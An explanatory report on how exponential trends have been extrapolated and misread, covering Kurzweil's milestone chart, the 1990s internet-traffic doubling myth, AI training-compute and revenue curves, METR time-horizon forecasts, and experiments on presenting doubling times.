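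In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed the problem when he extended the line. He concluded that the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a coming period of extremely fast change, should have been imminent instead of 40 years away. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) reports Drum's calculation that major innovations should already have been arriving about once a week.

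The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a more damaging objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether such trends come from joining up an arbitrary selection of milestones. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) goes further and argues that the pattern arises automatically when people list important events on a timeline fixed to the present day. People remember recent events in more detail, so they list more of them.

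The effect is easy to reproduce. Someone who lists events from 1,000, 300, 100, 30, 10 and 3 years ago gets waits of 700, 200, 70, 20 and 7 years between them. Each wait is about two thirds of the time from the event that began it to the present, which gives an almost perfect straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have listed events from 900, 1600, 1800, 1870, 1890 and 1897 and drawn the same line, with its countdown ending in 1900.

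Kurzweil had also plotted events from 15 lists by other people, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and these gave a straight line too. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit his argument, but the objection remains because the people who made the lists could all have had the same habit.

Kurzweil replied to Drum's extension that a straight line can't be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and that his chart was only meant to show past acceleration. He would accept extending a line on a semi-log chart with ordinary dates along the bottom, but only after checking that the underlying technologies could support more growth. He is right that an axis counting back from the present has no room for the future, but that also means the chart can't count down to anything, despite its title. Technology Liberation Front found Drum's extension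 a little unfair for the reason Kurzweil gave, but still found the title misleading because it implies that the present is special.

The objection does not show that change is not accelerating, only that this chart would look the same either way.

### Internet traffic and the 100 days

In April 1998 the United States Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. It said that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". A later page repeated the estimate and named UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying traffic across the internet's main links. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.6-fold in a year.

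A careful reader might have doubted the figure after seeing another table in the report, which showed that the number of computers connected to the internet had grown by only 52% in the year to July 1997. If traffic had grown 12.6-fold over the same period, traffic per connected computer would have risen about eightfold.

The claim spread quickly. The Associated Press, citing the government, reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Commerce officials used the figure in speech after speech, according to the blog post *Words Matter* (2003). Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, who wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999.

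In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and his colleague Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, estimated how much data the main American links carried each December. The table compares their estimates with the traffic that doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have produced.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
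| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

Internet traffic grew more than 90-fold from 1994 to 1996, doubling about every 112 days, so the claim that it doubled every 100 days was roughly true for those two years. Growth then returned to about a doubling a year, as in the early 1990s. By the end of 2000, the 100-day forecast was at least a thousand times too high.

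Forecasters had taken the doubling time from the steepest two years on record and applied it to later years. Both the forecast and the correction were exponentials, so nobody had confused an exponential with a power law. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites a 2002 study by a telecoms trade association. That study traced the claim to a press release from WorldCom, UUNET's parent company, and to the Commerce report, whose figure came from data that ended in 1996.

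A simple calculation would have exposed the error. Odlyzko took the traffic at the end of 1994 and assumed it doubled every three months for six years. Even with 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people then had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

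The claim also confused traffic with capacity, the most data a network could carry. Coluccio (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, reproduces a message in which Odlyzko says that WorldCom's claims between 1998 and 2000 were essentially all about capacity. At the end of 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. An investor who heard only the capacity figure would have concluded that demand was exploding, when the networks were getting emptier.

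Odlyzko reports that James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited the claim that traffic was doubling every three or four months when he discussed third-quarter 2000 results with financial analysts. Crowe offered it as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand in the next few years. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, says belief in this growth rate led more than a dozen companies to build networks. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecom crash of 2000 to investors realising that capacity far exceeded traffic.

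Odlyzko thought the claim had surely helped to inflate optical networking stocks and might have fed the wider technology bubble, but he could not separate its effect from the other reasons for buying.

Ten years later he asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. Odlyzko (2010), *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, reports that people who joined the industry late, especially at small firms, took the claim seriously. Some had seen their own traffic grow 1,000-fold in two years and assumed this was typical. Engineers at large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but mostly kept quiet. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim was useful to anyone asking for a bigger budget. One company feared that publishing its own slower growth would make people think it was losing customers to rivals.

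AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed the managers that it was about doubling, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share.

### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a post that measured how much computing power researchers used to train well-known AI systems. The amount grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. OpenAI estimated that it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew a little over tenfold a year.

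OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past growth could not show how long it would last, but that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would stop soon. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was more definite before a committee of the House of Representatives that summer. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said, "We expect this trend to continue", and added that the technology allowed substantial increases in computing power each year for at least five years.

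Within weeks, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for the compute trend to continue. The largest experiment had cost about $10 million, and staying on the trend would raise that cost tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. An experiment would cost $20 billion in about four years, roughly what Google or Amazon spent on all research and development, and $200 billion, or 1% of the American economy, in five or six years. A thousandfold cut in the price of computing would extend the trend by only three or four years.

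In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that borrowed OpenAI's title, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices. They compared the cost of one training run on the trend line with the costs of other large projects.

| When one training run would cost as much as | Approximate cost | Date on the trend line |
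|---|---|---|
| A model of one million petaFLOPS-days | $450 million | End of 2021 |
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole American economy for a year | | June 2026 |

A petaFLOPS-day is the work that a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. If the price of computing halved every four years, the last date would be only five months later, because a trend that doubles every 3.4 months cancels each halving in 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and might already have done so.

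The trend had probably begun to break before Brockman testified. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, by Carey's figures. GPT-3 came more than two and a half years later, in 2020, and used 3,640, which is less than twice as much. That was less than a fifth of the level on Lohn and Musser's trend line at the time.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was fourfold. Fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 16,000 over six years, while doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it by 2.4 million.

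Anthropic's models show that the industry fell far behind the 2018 trend line while AI kept improving. The line reached a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, at the end of 2021, yet most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26. Someone who had forecast AI's abilities from that line alone would have expected far larger models by 2026, or taken the end of the trend to mean the end of progress. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* warned early that OpenAI's data could be read as a sign that very capable systems might arrive soon, or that past progress had needed spending growth that nobody could sustain.

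Lohn and Musser expected better algorithms to contribute more to AI progress as growth in computing power slowed, but doubted they could fully make up for the slowdown. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress in 2026 supports the first part of that forecast.

### AI revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue is the steepest recent curve that investors have had to extrapolate. In November 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* reported from the company's securities filing that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

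On a linear chart, those figures make a hockey stick, because the first point is only 8% as high as the last. The table shows what an investor would forecast for the third quarter of 2027 by continuing the curve in each of four ways.

| Assumption for the next four quarters | Revenue multiplied by | Quarterly revenue, third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 144% a quarter | 35 | About $600 billion |
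| Grows 47% a quarter | 4.7 | About $80 billion |
| Adds the same number of dollars each quarter as in the last one | 2.3 | About $39 billion |
| Growth rate keeps falling by two thirds each quarter | 1.2 | About $21 billion |

The highest forecast is nearly 30 times the lowest, though every row starts from the same filing. The growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Exponential growth adds more in each period than in the one before, so by the third quarter revenue was no longer growing exponentially. A single quarter cannot establish a new trend, but it does rule out treating 144% as the company's normal growth rate.

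Limits on inputs are another reason to doubt the top row. Quarterly revenue of $600 billion would be $2.4 trillion a year, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Even growth of 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, is faster than growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.5-fold a year. To stay on that path, Anthropic would have to use a growing share of the world's chips or earn more from each one. Its share can grow for now because the leading companies use only part of the total, but Epoch AI thinks they could take up much of the rest within a few years. After that, the growth of their computing power would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

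OpenAI's growth is also hard to judge from its revenue figures. Companies often report annualized revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing". Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, a rate that would add about 20% in two months.

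In September, though, the widely reported figure was $70 billion. Axios explained in October 2026, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. An investor who plotted $70 billion for September and $50 billion for November would have seen a drop that came only from the change in counting method.

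AI shares fell sharply during the same weeks. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported that month in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, according to the Reuters article *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*.

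Published reports don't show which growth curve buyers or sellers had in mind, so the idea that investors believed in a hockey stick and then saw it bend is an inference from timing. Anthropic's filing came three days before the fall, and worry about returns on spending is partly worry about future revenue. Other facts count against the inference. When Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, buyers could already read about the slowdown in its filing. The shares still rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by December 4, though revenue had not changed that much in two weeks.

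The price investors have put on Anthropic shows how much depends on the growth curve. At $1.75 trillion, it is about 26 times the company's yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace. If revenue grew by 47% a quarter for a year, the same price would be between five and six times revenue, but if the growth rate kept falling by two thirds each quarter, it would still be about 21 times. The company has also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is some 13 times its current yearly revenue. Like the telecom companies that laid fibre in the 1990s, it will have to pay even if the growth doesn't come.

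### Steep forecasts that proved right

Internet engineers were right to plan for explosive growth in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko heard, though he was still trying to confirm it, that before that surge engineers at one large network routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts. At the height of the bubble, the marketing department was asking for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary, and this time the higher forecast was wrong.

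Brockman's testimony contained a good forecast as well as the bad one. The 3.4-month doubling did not last, but computing power did increase substantially every year for the next five years and beyond. In 2026 he testified in court that OpenAI had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and was projected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That is growth of more than 1,600-fold in nine years, or a doubling about every ten months. Few investors in 2017 would have forecast spending that high.

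Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so an investor who predicted in autumn 2025 that it would grow tenfold would have been too cautious. For revenue to grow tenfold the following year, it would have to rise about 78% every quarter, but it rose 47% in the last quarter on record.

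## Have forecasts of AI been too high or too low?

Since 2022, most forecasts of how well AI models would do on tests have been too low. The best-known forecast of training compute was too high, and so were most of the famous predictions that AI would replace workers or outthink people by a given date. Few forecasts of wider economic effects, such as changes in productivity or employment, have reached their target dates yet.

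### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 questions, out of the 172 they answered, that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks.

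| Test | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual result | Probability domain experts gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

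When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. All four of these events happened. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four came from the rapid improvement of language models, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have been wrong four times. The forecasters also gave their answers shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

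The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The experts' better results on AI may come from a general optimism about their own fields. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

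The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extension. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. AI benchmark scores are neither unlikely events nor slow to change, so forecasters should test trend extension separately on AI.

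### The seven-month trend after March 2025

In March 2025, METR published its estimate that AI models' time horizons double every seven months. The newest model in its data was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour. METR could not have fitted the trend to later models, so they are a fair test of it. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that period the trend multiplies the horizon by 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, so it predicts about 2.4 hours. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes.

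METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and the strength of this result depends on which version is used. On the old suite, the seven-month trend gives a prediction of 2 hours 17 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model's confidence interval runs from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours, which includes the prediction, so the result did not rule out the trend. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rises to 60 minutes, and the prediction for Opus 4.5 becomes 2 hours 26 minutes. Opus 4.5's measured horizon rises to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours, so the prediction is now below the interval.

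The prediction misses the interval narrowly, though. METR's exact doubling time is 196 days, closer to six and a half months than seven, which raises the prediction to 2 hours 38 minutes. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human timings widens the intervals by 14%, which would lower the bottom of this one to about 2 hours 36 minutes, just below the prediction. However, METR (2026) notes that the uncertainty is somewhat smaller when comparing two models than when judging one alone, because their results are correlated.

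Later models make the result much clearer. The table extrapolates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025 using a seven-month doubling time.

| Model | Months later | Predicted horizon | Reported horizon | Reported divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.5 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 9 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
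| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | About 12 hours | 3.8 |
| Best models in METR's November 2026 update | 21 | 8 hours | About 40 hours | 5 |

The prediction for Opus 4.6 is below even 5.3 hours, the bottom of the model's wide interval. The horizon doubled about every four months over the whole 21 months. The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, after publishing the figures in the first two rows, and had added longer and more open-ended tasks by November. The 40 hours is also Faisal's "about a work week" converted into hours.

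The choice of tasks affects both the individual horizons and the measured pace of growth. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late points make the trend line steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models.

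Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty is flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. This cannot explain why growth beat the trend, because every horizon in the table is longer than 30 minutes. The seven-month estimate also includes years when models were crossing that range, which should have made the earlier growth look faster.

### Forecasters who had seen the trend

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

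By late November the best models had time horizons of about 40 hours. If that figure is right, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The year is not over, and METR has changed its tasks since March, but so far the January forecast has been closer than the March guess that replaced it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In March 2025, Todd forecast that the main drivers of progress, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, would keep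 working through 2028. They have so far, but Todd's figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 were too low.

Some forecasts of AI capability were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change the scenario places a year away takes about 18 months. Preliminary figures in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%.

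When the *AI 2027* team graded its forecasts, it found that AI had progressed at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team considers this a worse indicator. It also found most of the scenario's descriptive predictions on schedule. Because the team was grading its own work, its finding that it had been too optimistic is more convincing than the opposite would have been. By these measures, AI progressed faster than METR's original trend and more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

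AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

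The Ledger and Todd scored different things, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A list of high-profile predictions contains more bold ones than a panel's answers to set questions. The Ledger also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd looked at how far off each group was. The Ledger's one correct forecast was about a contest with clear marking, while three of its four misses were about how people work.

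### Schrittwieser's argument

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared commentary on AI with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the exponential trend already pointed to a global outbreak but politicians and journalists still treated it as a remote possibility. He argued that people similarly see AI make mistakes in programming or design and conclude that it will never do such work well, although a few years earlier it could hardly do it at all.

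Schrittwieser relied on METR's chart and on GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. He included GDPval because METR's tasks are mostly software, and he pointed out that the best model was already close to matching the experts. Extending both trends, he predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, he expected models to often outperform experts on many tasks. He argued that extending straight lines on charts gives a better picture of the future than most experts do.

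Trusting the trend has worked well for forecasting test results. On METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 reached an eight-hour time horizon some months earlier than the seven-month doubling trend predicted. The trend was too low, but someone who trusted it in 2025 would still have expected much more progress than someone who thought AI had stalled.

Extending a trend line works only while whatever drives the trend continues, as the failed forecasts of internet traffic and training compute showed. Forecasts based on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling overestimated training compute by a factor of about 2.3 for each year that passed, judged by Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year. METR's trend has been too low by a factor of about 2.5 for each year since February 2025. Forecasters could not have told from the shape of either line whether it would prove too high or too low.

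There is too little evidence to say that forecasts of compute and spending usually run high. People remember the compute and traffic forecasts partly because they were so wrong. A fair sample would also include the ordinary budget forecasts that companies and analysts made in the same years.

The strongest objection to Schrittwieser is that, even if his trend is right, success on benchmarks does not determine how fast AI changes the economy. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR scored their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

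*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that top its capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. That counts against Schrittwieser's prediction that a model would match human experts in "many industries" by the end of 2026, although the tasks came from only one research organisation.

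The gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and work inside OpenAI and Google is even wider for the best model. Its estimated 80% horizon, the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time, was 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about 9 minutes). The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were also more than 110 times as long as those at either company.

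### From more code to more software

The most detailed evidence on how AI ability turns into economic output comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone.

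The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers from the same period might have been using AI tools privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations at each step, from writing code to publishing it.

| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
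|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Someone forecasting AI's effect on software would have expected a 17-fold increase based on lines of code, or a 180% rise based on commits, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link hypothesis, in which the steps that people still do limit the whole process. AI writes code quickly, but people have to review it and decide when it is ready.

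They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value far below 1 means that each needs the other. A simplified version of their model, for a single step and with invented equal weights, is

Y = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where Y is the output of the step, A is the work that AI supplies and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Suppose A and H both start at 1 and human effort stays the same. Doubling A raises output by 21%, multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and no further increase in A can raise it beyond that. If the amount of code AI writes grew exponentially, the output of software would rise at first and then level off, and an observer might wrongly conclude that AI itself had stopped improving. Output could grow again if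 people did more reviewing or if AI took over some of it. Demirer and colleagues find that agents already help at these later steps, while autocomplete helps only with writing code.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

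The study could understate the effect. It relies mostly on public code, so it misses much of the software that companies write for themselves. It also counts each release once, whether the release fixes a spelling mistake or adds a hundred features. But software is the field where AI is most advanced, so effects elsewhere could be even smaller.

Each further gain in software output has needed a very large gain in measured ability. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, while METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, over roughly the same years. Schrittwieser's supporters could still point out that the tools' effect on releases is growing.

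A slow start does not prove that the effect will stay small, because a delayed effect and a permanently small one look the same in the early years, just as an exponential and a sigmoid do. Demirer and colleagues recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about the gap between heavy investment in computers and weak productivity statistics.

There is too little evidence to say whether forecasts for the economy as a whole have been too high or too low. The tournament asked about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, but those questions resolve in 2030. It also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

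## Which ways of presenting AI trends lead to better forecasts?

People extend an exponential clearly better when they are told its doubling time, or when they are asked when it will reach a certain level instead of how high it will be on a certain date. The evidence for both comes from experiments about epidemics in 2020. Most other advice about AI charts rests on argument, and some of it makes a chart harder to read.

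### Doubling times and time gained

In March 2020, while Swiss schools and shops were closed, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele gave 459 non-STEM students a problem about an invented epidemic (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*). A country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day, reaching about a million after 30 days. Measures such as social distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day, resulting in about 13,000 cases after 30 days.

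Each student saw one of four versions. The versions gave growth either as a daily rate or as a doubling time (three days without the measures, eight days with them), and students answered either in cases after 30 days or in days until the country reached a million cases. Students also estimated how much the measures would help, where the correct answer is about 985,000 cases avoided, or about 50 days gained. The table shows the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit.

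| Growth given as | Answer in | Benefit of the measures | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases | 94% | 90% | 65% |
| Doubling time | Cases | 87% | 67% | 41% |
| Daily rate | Days | 44% | 42% | 54% |
| Doubling time | Days | 36% | 21% | 28% |

The share of students who misjudged the benefit of the measures was 58 percentage points lower with the best version of the question than with the worst. Asking for days instead of cases accounts for 50 of those points. Giving the doubling time alone cut the share by only 7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.07). It helped much more when students only had to forecast the fast epidemic, where it cut the share who were wrong by 24 points.

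These shares count only underestimates, so a version that made every student overestimate would score a perfect 0%. The median forecasts are more informative. For the fast epidemic, the median was 15,000 cases among students who saw the daily rate, which is too low by a factor of 67, and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time, which is too low by a factor of 4.

The improvement probably comes from easier arithmetic. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024. Working from the daily rate means calculating 1.26^30, which few people can do without a calculator, and the students had been asked not to use one. Asking for days also makes errors look smaller, since a forecast that is too low by a factor of 4 is off by only two doublings, or six days. But the median answer for the fast epidemic was exactly right, at 30 days, even among students who saw only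 the daily rate. A month is an obvious guess, so the round number may have made asking for days look more effective than it is.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) re-analysed the answers of the 227 students who had answered in cases, rather than running a second experiment. They found that knowing about exponential growth bias does not remove it. More than 80% of these students thought that other participants had underestimated the fast epidemic, yet most had underestimated it themselves.

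The paper also finds that students judged a policy's benefit more consistently after forecasting what would happen with it and without it. Each student's estimate of the benefit should equal the gap between that student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Among students who saw the daily rate, the estimate averaged 37% of the gap when the benefit question came first and 69% when both forecasts came first. Among those who saw doubling times, the figures were 14% and 81%, so doubling times did not make up for skipping the forecasts.

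### Correcting people's estimates

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested two other remedies on Americans recruited online in March 2020. Each of its three studies had more than 500 participants, according to a press release on therapytoronto.ca.

One remedy was a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days. People who read it gave estimates of the previous week's cases that curved upward more, as the real numbers had.

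The other remedy was to forecast in steps. Everyone in this study was told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then forecast the number 15 days later. Half of them first had to estimate the numbers after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Their final forecasts were 173% higher on average than those of people who forecast day 15 directly, so many people who were given only the doubling time must have forecast far too few cases.

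Both remedies also produced statistically significant increases in support for social distancing. The choice of axis had little effect on opinions in the studies described earlier, so a correction that makes people work through the growth may change opinions more than a better chart would.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the stepwise test on 128 German students that November. The students were told that American cases had risen from about 25,000 on March 22 to about 50,000 on March 25, and were asked for the number on April 9. Students who worked in steps, with a hint to double the number every three days, gave estimates 142% higher on average. They were more willing to accept limits on social contact, but not clearly more willing to accept masks, closed restaurants or part-time schooling.

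Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10% to 15% of the participants had answered carelessly. Careless answers in this task are usually too high, so they would have raised the American averages.

Five doublings from 50,000 give 1.6 million, the answer the students were supposed to get close to. But growth slowed, and the United States had recorded fewer than 500,000 cases by April 9, so a student who extended the curve perfectly would have overestimated by a factor of more than three.

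### What carries over to AI

No published experiment seems to compare ways of presenting AI trends. Meikle and Bonner tested what people believe about AI, not how charts or wording change their forecasts. The case for presenting AI trends as doubling times is therefore inferred from research on epidemics.

It is reasonable to infer that people do the arithmetic better with doubling times than with annual percentages. Someone who hears that a 40-hour time horizon doubles every four months can count three doublings in a year and reach 320 hours, but probably couldn't get there from "700% a year".

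The case for doubling times is weaker when readers must choose the curve, because a doubling time presents growth as exponential whether or not it is. Unlike the participants in 2020, readers of AI forecasts do not know what rule the growth follows. In 1998, investors were told that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and calculating more accurately from that figure would have led them more surely to the wrong answer. A writer can reduce this danger by giving the dates over which the quantity doubled. For example, "doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025" describes past growth, while "doubles every seven months" suggests that growth will continue at that rate.

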